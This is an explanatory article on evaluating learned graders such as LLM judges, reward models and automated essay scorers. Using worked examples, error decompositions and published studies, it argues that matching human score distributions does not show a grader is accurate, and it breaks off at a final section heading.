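# Why matching label distributions does not show a learned grader is accurate

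## Learned graders and the comparison of score distributions

A learned grader is a model trained or prompted to score items, such as school essays or chatbot responses, in place of a human rater. An item's label is the score that people give it, whether from one rater or several combined. Testing agencies use learned graders to mark millions of written answers, and AI developers use them to train and evaluate other models. Someone has to check a grader's scores against the labels before anyone relies on it. A quick way is to see whether the two sets of scores have the same average and spread. This does not show whether the grader is accurate, because accuracy depends on how closely each item's score matches its own label.

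### How models came to stand in for raters

A reward model is a learned grader whose scores developers use to train another model or select among its outputs. An auto-rater is a learned grader used for evaluation. It is usually a large language model (LLM) prompted with instructions and a marking scheme, and many researchers call it an LLM judge.

Early automatic scores for generated text counted the words that a text shared with a reference. Models trained to maximise those counts produced clumsy text with high scores, and the field moved to metrics that compare meaning and then to learned metrics. Gehrmann (2025) traces this history in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* and argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, because both take in generated content and return a score for its quality. Yet fewer than 10% of the citations that Gehrmann counted crossed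 between the two research fields.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that reward models are usually trained on comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives the responses scores r₁ and r₂, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, converts these into the probability that people prefer the first: 1/(1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% probability that people prefer the first response, and so do scores of 102 and 101. The average of the reward model's raw scores therefore has no fixed relation to the average of human ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and anyone who wants to compare the two has to rescale first. An auto-rater prompted to use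 the human scale does not have this problem.

Checking a grader item by item requires a validation set in which each item has both a label and a grader score. Hughes and Alexander (2026), in *Evaluating AI performance on end-to-end data science projects*, built a small one from 40 student projects. Two people independently marked every project on 17 categories worth 45 points in all, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Two candidate auto-raters marked the same projects three times each. A scatter plot shows the human total against the machine total for each project. Claude Sonnet 4.5's totals differed from the human totals by 3.0 points on average and GPT-5.2's by 6.3, so Hughes and Alexander chose Sonnet to mark 45 projects produced by nine AI models.

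They had tuned their prompts on ten of the 40 projects, which probably made the result look slightly better than it should. Larger programmes hold some items back for evaluation. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes a split for the state reading and writing tests in which 70% of the human-scored responses train the scoring engine, 15% train the step that combines its component models, and 15% are used to evaluate it.

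### The quantities involved

Suppose five essays have labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a grader scores them 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5, in the same order.

| Term | Meaning | In the five essays |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal distribution | How often each score occurs, ignoring which item got it | Labels: every score once. Grader: 2 twice, 3 once, 5 twice |
| Joint distribution | How often each pair of label and grader score occurs on the same item | Label 4 with grader score 5: one essay in five |
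| Mean | The sum of the scores divided by their number | Labels 3.0, grader 3.4 |
| Median | The middle score when all stand in order | Labels 3, grader 3 |
| Standard deviation (SD) | The square root of the average squared distance from the mean | Labels 1.41, grader 1.36 |
| Correlation (r) | The average product of the two scores' distances from their own means, divided by the product of the two SDs; it runs from −1 to 1 | 1.8/(1.41 × 1.36) = 0.94 |
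| Mean squared error (MSE) | The average squared difference between grader score and label | (1 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/5 = 0.4 |

The mean, median and SD depend only on the marginal distributions, so two separate lists of scores are enough to compute them. Correlation and MSE depend on the joint distribution, so computing them requires knowing which grader score belongs with which label. A grader has matched marginals when its scores and the labels have the same marginal distribution, or at least the same mean, median and spread. Per-item agreement is how close the grader's score is to the label on the same item.

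### The argument from matching distributions

People who validate a grader by its matched marginals seldom spell out their reasoning. Written as premises and a conclusion, it would go like this:

1. An accurate grader would reproduce the distribution of human scores.
2. This grader reproduces the distribution of human scores.
3. Therefore this grader is accurate.

A match between a learned grader's score distribution and the label distribution does not prove that the grader is accurate, because an inaccurate grader can produce the same distribution. Most people who rely on this comparison would presumably accept the weaker claim that a match makes accuracy more likely. How much more likely depends on how many inaccurate graders would also pass the check.

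### Where people make the comparison

Educational testing has the most settled practice. Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed a set of thresholds in 2012 that testing organisations still use, and Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, restate them:

- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a chance-corrected measure of per-item agreement, or the correlation between machine and human scores should reach .70. A correlation of .70 means that the machine scores account for roughly half of the variance in the human ones.
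- Agreement between machine and human should fall less than .10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The standardized mean difference (SMD) should stay under .15. This is the gap between the mean grader score and the mean label, divided by the SD of the labels (some programmes divide by a pooled SD instead).

Only the SMD compares distributions, and it uses just their means. On one writing item in the study by Casabianca and colleagues, scored from 0 to 2, the first human rater's scores had a mean of 1.43 and an SD of 0.63. The limit therefore allowed the machine's mean to differ from the rater's by about 0.09 points, and it differed by 0.01. The invented grader with the five essays has an SMD of 0.28, so it would fail despite its correlation of 0.94.

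Texas applies these limits in a hybrid system that scored 9.69 million responses in spring 2024, about 72% of them by machine alone. The Texas Education Agency report classes the SMD as a "distributional measure." An item that meets the SMD limit must also pass on QWK, and usually on the rate of exact agreement.

Developers can also make the means and SDs match by rescaling the machine scores. They subtract the machine mean from each score, multiply by the ratio of the human SD to the machine SD, and add the human mean. Casabianca and colleagues call this "a popular scaling method", and there is good reason to use it when item scores add up to a test total, because an item with a wider spread counts for more. Scaling makes the means and SDs agree on the sample used for it, but doesn't change the correlation with the labels. A reader who sees equal means and SDs in a validation report should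 find out whether the developers rescaled the scores.

Studies of AI marking in universities tend to use significance tests rather than a fixed limit. A t-test checks whether a gap between two means is larger than chance would readily produce. Saez, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for AI-assisted grading*, include the independent-samples version, which ignores that the human and machine marks are for the same assignments. Impey, Wenger and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science*, concluded that GPT-4's grades were comparable to an instructor's because tests found no significant difference. *Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions* reports "non-significant discrepancies" between a human median of 62.5 and a GPT-4 median of 70. A small sample can easily give a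 non-significant result. All three studies also looked at per-item differences in some form, so they did not rely on averages alone.

*Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information*, which compared six chatbots on questions about heart disease, is probably the study that relies most on averages. It presents its auto-raters as confirming the human evaluation because their mean scores put the chatbots in much the same order. Those means ranged only from 4.46 to 4.68, with SDs of about 0.6. The auto-raters' scores were also higher and less variable than the human ones, so even the overall score distributions did not match. Still, showing that auto-raters can rank six chatbots requires less than showing that they score single answers accurately.

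Machine-learning papers usually make this comparison by overlaying two histograms. *Uniworld-V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to help choose a reward model for training an image editor. The researchers tried six ways of scoring edited images, collected 800 such images, and had people rate each from 1 to 5. They wrote that a similar distribution suggests that the reward model has "a similar tendency and preference scale with humans". The method they favoured had the histogram closest to the human one, and they described it as better calibrated to human perception of quality. It also ordered 74.74% of image pairs as people did, against 67.01% for the runner-up, which is much stronger evidence for their choice than the histograms are.

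Other papers with histograms give reasons for caution. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), a study of auto-raters for software engineering, reports that the methods best aligned with people "closely replicate the distribution of human scores". An exception was Prometheus 2, a model fine-tuned for grading, whose scores peaked in a comparable place and were fairly balanced, but whose alignment with people was not high. In *RewardVerse*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini-3.1-Pro score about a thousand generated videos with and without a written rubric. With the rubric, the model's mean score dropped from 0.40 to 0.58 points below the human mean, but its correlation with human ratings rose from .490 to .593. Tang and colleagues used their histograms to diagnose faults, such as scores bunched in a narrow band, and reported correlations and pairwise accuracy separately.

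### How common it is as the only evidence

Reward-model and auto-rater papers from 2025 and 2026 seem rarely to rely on matching score distributions as the only evidence for a grader. They usually report per-item or pairwise measures. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires an auto-rater to reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores before it takes a second test of agreement. *PAST-Bench* (2026) reports that its auto-rater came within 0.25 of the average human score on 68.8% of 48 doubly scored samples, and within 0.5 on 91.7%. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) abandons comparisons of absolute scores because the range of some reward models shifts between datasets, and instead counts how many of 500 image pairs each model ordered as people had. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that generates interactive teaching pages, relies on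 rank agreement over 128 human-rated pages to assess its reward, whose mean was 0.54 when the human mean was 0.25.

*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 65 studies and recorded QWK for 38 of them, a correlation for 22 and some other index for the remaining five. These counts cannot show how many papers rely on averages alone, because the review included only studies that reported an agreement index. It excluded 41 of the 106 papers read in full, mostly because they lacked quantitative agreement data. Some of those may have compared only means, while others may have had no numbers at all.

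### Why people compare distributions anyway

An obvious reason to compare score distributions is that human marking is expensive. Hughes and Alexander's 40 projects required 1,360 human judgments, because two markers scored each project in 17 categories, and Texas sent more than 900,000 randomly chosen responses to human raters in a single season. A comparison of distributions can use existing human scores, even if they are for different items from the ones the grader scored. A university could compare last year's human marks with this year's machine marks, but it would have to assume that the two years' essays were equally good.

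Comparing score distributions also appeals because the result is easy to chart. Two overlaid histograms take a few seconds to read, on a scale the reader already knows, whereas a kappa of .70 needs explaining. Looking at the distribution also catches some gross faults. While developing *CogEvol*, the team found that its auto-rater was giving 91% of one model's pages the maximum score for scientific correctness. They needed only a tally of the auto-rater's own scores to spot the problem, with no human labels, and new prompts cut the share to 3%.

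## Why identical score distributions allow any level of accuracy

A grader can match the label distribution exactly whether its scores are nearly right, useless or completely backwards. Suppose three graders score ten essays whose labels are in the first row below, with the essays in the same order in every row.

| | Scores for essays 1 to 10 | Mean | Median | SD | r | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
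| Labels | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 | | |
| Grader A | 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Grader B | 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 | 0 | 4 |
| Grader C | 5, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 | −1 | 8 |

Each grader uses every score from 1 to 5 twice, so all three histograms match the labels' histogram exactly. Grader A is never more than one point off. Grader B gives one of the two worst essays a 5 and one of the two best a 1, and its scores average 3 for bad, middling and good essays alike. Grader C reverses the ranking. Comparing only means, medians, SDs or histograms would show a perfect match for all three graders.

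Grader B is less accurate than giving every essay a 3, which would produce an MSE of 2, half of B's. But B would pass a comparison of histograms, while the constant scores would fail because their histogram would be a single bar.

### The shuffling test

There are 113,400 different ways to assign these ten scores to the ten essays. One matches the labels exactly, and another is Grader C's assignment. Across all of them, the average correlation with the labels is 0 and the average MSE is 4, so Grader B does about as well as random assignment of the scores.

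We can therefore test any statistic offered as evidence of accuracy by shuffling the grader's scores at random among the items and computing the statistic again. Shuffling breaks every connection between an item and its score. If the statistic is the same after every shuffle, it cannot be evidence of accuracy, because randomly assigned scores would produce the same value.

Shuffling a grader's scores among the responses leaves the SMD unchanged, so the SMD cannot measure accuracy. The same is true of comparisons of medians, overlaid histograms and the independent-samples t-test. Correlation, MSE, QWK and pairwise accuracy all change under the shuffle, so they at least depend on which response received which score.

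Passing a paired t-test doesn't show that a grader is accurate. The test checks whether the differences between grader score and label on each item average zero. For fixed SDs, these differences vary more when the grader's scores correlate less with the labels, which makes a gap between the means harder to detect. Suppose a grader scores 100 essays an average of 0.3 points too high, and its scores and the labels both have an SD of 1.41. If the correlation is 0.9, t is about 4.7 and the gap is highly significant. If the correlation is 0, t is 1.5 and the gap is not significant, so the useless grader passes the test.

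The shuffling test also applies to groups of answers. In the study of six chatbots that answered questions about heart disease, shuffling the auto-rater's scores among all the answers would have changed the chatbots' averages, but shuffling them among one chatbot's answers would have left its average the same. So the averages can support a ranking of the chatbots, but they can't show whether the scores of single answers are accurate.

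### The part of the error that matching removes

Researchers who compare simulations with measurements have long had a formula that splits the MSE into a part that depends only on the marginal distributions and a part that also depends on how the values are paired. In the derivation below, μ is a mean, σ is an SD, x is the grader's scores and y is the labels.

1. The average of any squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. Applied to the difference x − y, this gives MSE = (μx − μy)² + the variance of x − y.
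2. The variance of a difference is σx² + σy² − 2rσxσy.
3. Since σx² + σy² = (σx − σy)² + 2σxσy, the terms rearrange into

MSE = (μx − μy)² + (σx − σy)² + 2σxσy(1 − r).

*Comparing Simulated and Measured Values Using Mean Squared Deviation and its Components* (Kobayashi and Salam, 2000) recommends these three components for judging simulation models. *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria* (Gupta, Kling and colleagues, 2009) derives the same formula for models of river flow. The formula is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any set of paired scores, including those of a learned grader.

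Matching the means removes the first term, and matching the SDs removes the second. The third term remains, and with equal SDs it equals 2σ²(1 − r). The label variance in the ten-essay example is 2, so the MSE is 4(1 − r), which gives the table's values of 0.4, 4 and 8.

The grader that scored five essays 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5 when their labels were 1 to 5 has the same MSE as Grader A, 0.4. Of that, 0.16 comes from its high mean, 0.003 from its slightly narrow spread and 0.237 from imperfect correlation with the labels. Rescaling its scores to the labels' mean and SD would lower the MSE to about 0.25. Rescaling Grader A's scores would not change its MSE, because none of its error comes from the mean or the spread.

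The SMD limit covers little of the possible error. By the same arithmetic, an SMD of .15 adds .15², or about 2% of the label variance, to the MSE. A correlation of .70, the lowest that the usual testing thresholds allow, adds 60% of the label variance when the SDs are equal. If a grader only just met both limits, the gap in means would account for less than a twentieth of its squared error.

Scoring every item at the label mean gives an MSE of σ². A grader whose scores match the labels' mean and SD has an MSE of 2σ²(1 − r), where r is its correlation with the labels, so it does better than constant scoring only if r is above 0.5. Hydrologists measure the improvement over constant prediction with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, 1 − MSE/σ². *On typical range, sensitivity, and normalization of Mean Squared Error* (2011) points out that this efficiency depends linearly on the correlation once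 the mean and variability match. Substituting the matched grader's MSE gives an efficiency of 2r − 1. At a correlation of 0.4, the efficiency is −0.2, so the grader's MSE is 20% higher than if it had given every item the label mean.

Even MSE can fall largely because the distribution of predictions moves closer to that of the true values. In *Breaking the Correlation Plateau*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to predict numbers on eight standard datasets. On every dataset, the correlation between predictions and true values levelled off while the MSE was still falling. They explain that training can keep lowering the MSE by adjusting the mean and scale of the predictions, with little gain in correlation.

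### How much the marginals leave open

A weather forecaster can likewise predict rain on the right number of days but choose the wrong days. In *A general framework for forecast verification*, Murphy and Winkler (1987) based forecast assessment on the joint distribution of forecasts and observations. Many joint distributions can share the same two marginal distributions, within limits given by the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds.

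For any grader score s and label t, let F be the share of items the grader scores at s or below, and G the share with labels at t or below. The share of items that meet both conditions lies between max(0, F + G − 1) and min(F, G). In the ten-essay example, 40% of the labels and 40% of each grader's scores are 2 or lower, so the share of essays where the label and score are both 2 or lower can range from 0 to 40%. It is 40% for Grader A, 20% for Grader B and 0 for Grader C.

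A grader reaches the upper bound at every pair of values when it ranks the items in the same order as the labels, and the lower bound when it ranks them in the opposite order. With identical marginals, the same order means zero error. Graders that follow the correct order on some items and the reverse order on others can, with enough items, have any correlation between the lowest and the highest. The lowest is −1 only if the label distribution is symmetric. An asymmetric distribution differs from its mirror image, so a grader that matches it can't perfectly reverse the labels, which limits how bad the grader can be.

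Suppose the labels are yes or no, and people and the grader each accept a share p of the items. Let e be the share of items that people accept and the grader rejects. Because the totals are equal, the grader must also accept a share e that people reject. Accuracy, the share of items on which the two agree, is therefore 1 − 2e. Since e cannot be larger than p or 1 − p, accuracy can range from 1 − 2·min(p, 1 − p) to 1.

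| Share of items people accept | Lowest possible accuracy | Average accuracy if the grader accepts the right number at random | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| p = 0.9 | 80% | 82% | 100% |

At p = 0.5, matching the label distribution does not guarantee any minimum accuracy above zero. At p = 0.9, it guarantees 80% accuracy, but a grader can reach 80% without catching a single bad answer. If ten of 100 answers are bad, a grader that accepts all ten and rejects ten good ones matches the distribution and is right 80 times. Accepting every answer would be right 90 times.

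The bounds still apply when the marginals don't quite match. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, teaches verification with an invented year in which forecasters predicted rain on 120 days and it rained on 105. The ratio of predicted to actual rain days is 1.14, but the group warns that this score "only measures relative frequencies". Those totals would allow the forecasts to be correct on anywhere from 140 to 350 of the 365 days. They were correct on 304 days, or 83%, which can be calculated only from the day-by-day record.

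### Matching the distributions after the fact

Developers can deliberately make the machine scores match the human distribution. Quantile mapping goes further than rescaling by trying to match the whole histogram. It replaces each machine score with the human score at the same percentile. If the median machine score is 4 and the median human score is 3, a 4 becomes a 3. Neither method can move a lower-scored item above a higher-scored one, though quantile mapping can give two different scores the same new value. Quantile mapping also can't separate items that the grader scored equally, so the match is often only approximate on a scale with few possible scores.

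Quantile mapping doesn't use any information about which label belongs to which item. Applying it to Grader C's scores would change nothing, because their histogram already matches that of the labels. *ActTraitBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models behave, uses a version of it to adjust auto-raters' scores to fit the distribution of human answers to a personality questionnaire. That may be a sensible way to put the scores on a familiar scale, but the adjustment produces the resemblance to the human distribution, so the resemblance can't count as a finding about the auto-rater.

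In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) compared 17 ways of adjusting the scores of four language models on five datasets, all with human ratings from 1 to 5. The median rank correlation with the human ratings was a mediocre .494 both before and after adjustment. But their version of quantile mapping cut the median absolute error by 31%, to 0.53 points, and raised the share of exact matches by about as much, to 55%. So when an auto-rater is too generous or too strict, matching the distributions can bring its individual scores closer to their labels without improving its ranking.

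Agreement also varies widely among graders that use the same matching step. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built an auto-rater that fills in a checklist, cites evidence from the text and converts the result to the human scale. The conversion applies a regression and then a quantile mapping, both using 200 labelled examples. Across four datasets and four language models, agreement on new items, measured by QWK, ranged from .21 to .72.

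Hong and colleagues also applied the same conversion to scores from simpler methods. On a set of student essays, asking GPT-4o-mini directly for a score gave a QWK of .46, which the conversion raised to .54. The checklist method with the same model and conversion reached .71. On a set of summaries, the checklist's advantage almost disappeared, with a QWK of .40 against .37 for direct scoring. The conversion did help in some cases. Removing it from the checklist method lowered QWK from .61 to .50 on texts generated from structured data. On the essays, QWK fell from .71 to .66, which is within the margin of error.

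Quantile mapping can do harm when the original scores contain little information. *How suitable is quantile mapping for postprocessing GCM precipitation forecasts?* (Zhao, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) tested it on seasonal rainfall forecasts from a climate model. It was very good at correcting forecasts that were too wet or too dry overall, but where the raw forecasts had no significant positive correlation with the rainfall, the mapped forecasts tended to do worse than the historical record alone. The break-even correlation of 0.5 suggests that this happens because mapping gives weak forecasts the full variability of real rainfall, and most of that variability then falls in the wrong seasons.

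### A judge trained towards the right histogram

Developers can also train a grader to match the label distribution. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes such a grader, a reward model called a judge, built to help train a language model for Indian languages. The judge reads two responses to a prompt, rates the helpfulness of each, and gives a rank to show which is better. Its training rewarded correct ranks and reduced the reward for ratings far from the targets. A "rank balance" term also adjusted the reward over each batch of verdicts.

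Raj and colleagues report that the rank-balance term reduced the total variation distance between the predicted and target rank histograms from 0.327 to 0.083 "without lowering accuracy". This distance is the share of verdicts that would have to change rank for the two histograms to match, so that share fell from about a third to about a twelfth.

That large improvement in the histogram does not show that the judge became more accurate. The technical appendix on the judge's reward gives accuracy scores for the finished judge, including 90.8 on RM-Bench, a test of picking the better of two responses, but none for a judge trained without the term. The wording implies only that accuracy did not fall. Raj and colleagues don't present the histogram as evidence of accuracy either. They write that calibration "rather than accuracy" kept improving, and by calibration they seem to mean how closely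 the judge's ratings fit the target scale.

The distance between the label distributions could shrink by three quarters without any change in accuracy. A judge might pick the right response most of the time but call nearly every winner "much better" when half of them should be "slightly better". Changing a random half of those verdicts to "slightly better" would correct the distribution without changing any of the winners.

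Exact agreement between predicted and target ranks cannot exceed 1 minus the total variation distance between their distributions. The new term raised this ceiling from 67% to 92%. That has some value, because a judge limited to 67% agreement on exact ranks has a real problem, but the higher ceiling doesn't show how far below it the judge's agreement was.

Another weakness is that most of the training pairs got their preference labels from Google's Gemini Flash, so the judge learned to match another model's distribution. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated it against human preferences in Indian languages.

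### Why a mismatch proves error

Mismatched distributions, however, can show that a grader is inaccurate. None of the three terms in the MSE identity can be negative (the third is zero when the correlation is undefined), so the first two together set a minimum for the MSE. Two unpaired lists of scores are enough to calculate this minimum. If a grader's mean is half a point too high, its MSE is at least 0.25, however well it ranks the items.

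The full histograms give a higher minimum error than the means and SDs do. Pairing the grader's scores with the labels, both sorted from lowest to highest, gives the smallest possible average absolute error and the smallest possible MSE. That average absolute error is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. For the five essays that the grader scored 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5, the means and SDs imply an MSE of at least 0.163, while the sorted lists imply at least 0.4. The grader put those essays in the right order, so its actual MSE is 0.4.

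The true error is usually well above the minimum. Subasic and colleagues tested auto-raters on new items after quantile mapping. The median Wasserstein distance from the human ratings was 0.26, and the median absolute error was about twice that.

Comparing means can also catch faults that correlation misses. Adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged, so two auto-raters with the same correlation can differ greatly in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) had several language models score the same 977 essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. It describes a gap in severity of 219 points, or about 44 points on each of the five skills the exam marks, which is more than one 40-point step on a skill's marking scale.

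A mismatch between the score and label distributions proves error only if both cover the same items and use the same scale. A gap between this year's machine marks and last year's human marks doesn't prove error, nor does a gap between a reward model's raw mean and the human mean. Any error is also relative to the labels, which can be wrong themselves.

A mismatch also does not show that one grader is worse than another. A grader that scored all ten essays in the example half a point too high would have an MSE of 0.25, lower than Grader A's, and subtracting half a point from each score would make it perfect. The better grader may also have a narrower spread of scores than the labels, since Gupta and colleagues show that squared error is smallest when the predictions' SD is r times that of the observations.

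### How much weight a match carries

Matching score distributions rule out large errors in overall severity and large differences in spread. Some bad graders have those faults, so a match should raise confidence in a grader a little.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all candidate graders are accurate. If 80% of the accurate graders and 40% of the inaccurate ones match the label distribution, a match raises the probability that a grader is accurate from 50% to 67%. But if the developers rescaled every candidate's scores to fit that distribution before the comparison, every candidate would match and the probability would stay at 50%.

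So how the match came about matters more than how close it is. If a prompted language model has never seen the human scores, a matching distribution is mildly encouraging, because the model could easily have been too generous. A trained model can match because of how it was fitted. Ordinary linear regression, for example, reproduces the label mean exactly on its training data, even if its only input is the number of commas in an essay. After regression, rescaling or quantile mapping, a match on new items shows mainly that the new items resemble the old ones.

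Many current language models that apply a marking scheme to essays and reproduce the human score distribution probably also rank the essays sensibly, unlike Grader B. But the reason to believe this is what people already know about language models, and the matching histogram adds little to that. "Sensible ranking" is also too vague for most purposes, since it could describe a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9. When the distributions match, the MSE at a correlation of 0.5 is five times as large as at 0.9.

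## Calibration, discrimination and the spread of accurate scores

An accurate grader's scores usually vary less than the labels. If an essay could deserve anything from a 2 to a 5, a score near the middle risks a smaller squared error than a score at either end. A grader that keeps its squared errors low therefore gives few extreme scores, and stretching its scores until their histogram matches the labels' makes them less accurate on average. How much accuracy is lost depends on how strongly the scores correlate with the labels.

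### Four properties of a grader

Calling a grader "well calibrated" can mean several things, so it helps to keep four properties apart:

- Equal means: the average score equals the average label.
- Equal marginals: each score occurs as often among the grader's scores as among the labels.
- Calibration: for every score s, the items that the grader scores at s have labels that average s.
- Discrimination: better items tend to get higher scores.

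The comparison below uses the same ten essays, whose labels are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. It includes four new graders and Grader B, whose scores match the label distribution but have no correlation with the labels.

| Grader | Scores for essays 1 to 10 | Equal means | Equal marginals | Calibrated | Discriminates | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 4 | Yes | No | No | No | 3 |
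| Grader B | 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, 3, 2, 4, 1, 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| Constant | 3 every time | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Generous | 3, 3, 3.5, 3.5, 4, 4, 4.5, 4.5, 5, 5 | No | No | No | Perfectly | 1.5 |
| Two-mark | 1.8 five times, then 4.2 five times | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with many ties | 0.56 |

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) describes a calibrated prediction as one that people can take "at face value". The constant grader's scores are calibrated, since the essays it scores at 3 have an average label of 3, but those scores are useless for choosing the best essay. The generous grader ranks the essays perfectly but is not calibrated, since an essay it scores at 4 has a label of 3.

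The generous grader is much easier to repair than the constant grader. Doubling the generous grader's scores and subtracting 5 gives the correct label for every essay, whereas no rescaling can make the constant grader separate good essays from bad. Developers can usually fix calibration with a modest number of labels, but they generally need a better grader to improve discrimination.

A calibrated grader's mean score equals the mean label, because the items given any score s have labels that average s. The alternating grader shows that equal means don't guarantee calibration. Weather forecasters have long kept such properties separate. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research reports that the meteorologist Allan Murphy described nine attributes of forecast quality, which list bias (whether the means agree), association (correlation, for example) and accuracy separately.

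Equal marginals correspond to what *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) calls marginal calibration. Forecasts that give a whole probability distribution for each day are marginally calibrated if the average of the predicted distributions equals the distribution of actual outcomes. The paper describes this as "the equality of forecast climate and actual climate".

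A forecaster can be marginally calibrated while reading the evidence backwards. In an example from Gneiting and colleagues, each day has a signal that is equally likely to point to warm or cold weather, and the weather follows the signal with some random variation. One forecaster predicts warmth whenever the signal points to cold, and cold whenever it points to warmth. This forecaster is marginally calibrated because, over a long period, the forecasts contain the right mixture of warm and cold. Another forecaster ignores the signal and issues the same long-run distribution every day. That forecaster is also marginally calibrated, but needs ranges 41% wider to cover 90% of outcomes than a forecaster who uses the signal properly. Gneiting and colleagues warn that passing their checks can lead people to accept "forecasts that might in fact be far from ideal".

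The *Uniworld-V2* researchers, who described the reward model with the closest histogram as better calibrated, used the word in roughly this marginal sense.

### Measuring discrimination and calibration

Suppose an auto-rater estimates the probability that each of 100 answers is correct, and 50 of them are. It gives 50 answers a probability of 0.9, and 35 of these are correct. It gives the other 50 a probability of 0.1, and 15 of these are correct. Its average estimate, 0.5, equals the share of correct answers.

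The usual measure of discrimination for yes-or-no labels is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. In the example, a correct answer has a 70% chance of being in the high group and a wrong answer has a 70% chance of being in the low group. The correct answer scores higher 49% of the time and ties 42% of the time, so the AUC is 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 0 means a perfectly reversed order. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the AUC unchanged, so the AUC cannot measure calibration.

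Expected calibration error (ECE) does the opposite job. To calculate it, researchers sort the items into bins by predicted probability and compare the average prediction in each bin with the share of items in it that are correct. They then average the absolute gaps, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |o_b − p_b|

Here n_b is the number of items in bin b, n is the total, p_b is the average prediction in the bin and o_b is the share correct. Both groups in the example are off by 0.2, so the ECE is 0.2. The same sum works for scores from 1 to 5 if o_b is the average label.

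The ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. With a single bin, it is the gap between the two means, so the overconfident auto-rater would get a perfect 0. With very many bins, each holds only a few items, and chance gaps raise the ECE of even a calibrated grader.

The Brier score covers both properties. It is the MSE for yes-or-no labels, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and Murphy showed how to split it into three parts:

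Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between a prediction and the share correct among the items that received it. It is a penalty, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall share correct. It is large when the predictions sort the items into groups with very different shares correct. Uncertainty is the overall share correct times the overall share wrong, which no grader can change.

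| Predictions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 for the same groups | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

The overconfident auto-rater's scores carry information about the answers, but they are so exaggerated that its Brier score equals that of a constant guess. Replacing 0.9 with 0.7 and 0.1 with 0.3 improves its Brier score without changing the ranking.

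Gneiting and Resin apply the same split to scores on any numerical scale, where it becomes MSE = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty. Uncertainty is now the variance of the labels, which is 2 for the ten essays. Grader A, which matched the label distribution, scored those essays 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 and 5. The labels average 1.5 for the essays it scored 1 and also for those it scored 2, and they average 3.5 for those it scored 3 and for those it scored 4. Its MSE is 0.2 − 1.8 + 2 = 0.4. Replacing each score with the average label of the essays that received it (1.5, 3.5 or 5) would halve the MSE, but the scores would no longer match the label distribution.

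The discrimination term in this split does not depend on direction. Grader C, which scored the essays in exactly reverse order, gets the maximum of 2 because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it. The reversal is counted in its miscalibration, which is 8.

Medical statisticians also distinguish stricter and looser forms of calibration. Van Calster and colleagues set out a hierarchy for clinical risk models in 2016:

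- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the event.
- Weak calibration: in addition, the predictions are on the whole neither too extreme nor too moderate.
- Moderate calibration: among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, 20% have the event, and likewise for every other risk.
- Strong calibration: this holds for every combination of patient characteristics.

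A grader is calibrated at the moderate level if the items it scores s have labels that average s, for every score s. It could still score long essays half a point too high and short ones half a point too low, provided the two errors cancel at every score. Equal mean scores and labels establish only the lowest level of calibration, and equal marginal distributions are not one of the levels.

### Why calibrated scores vary less than labels

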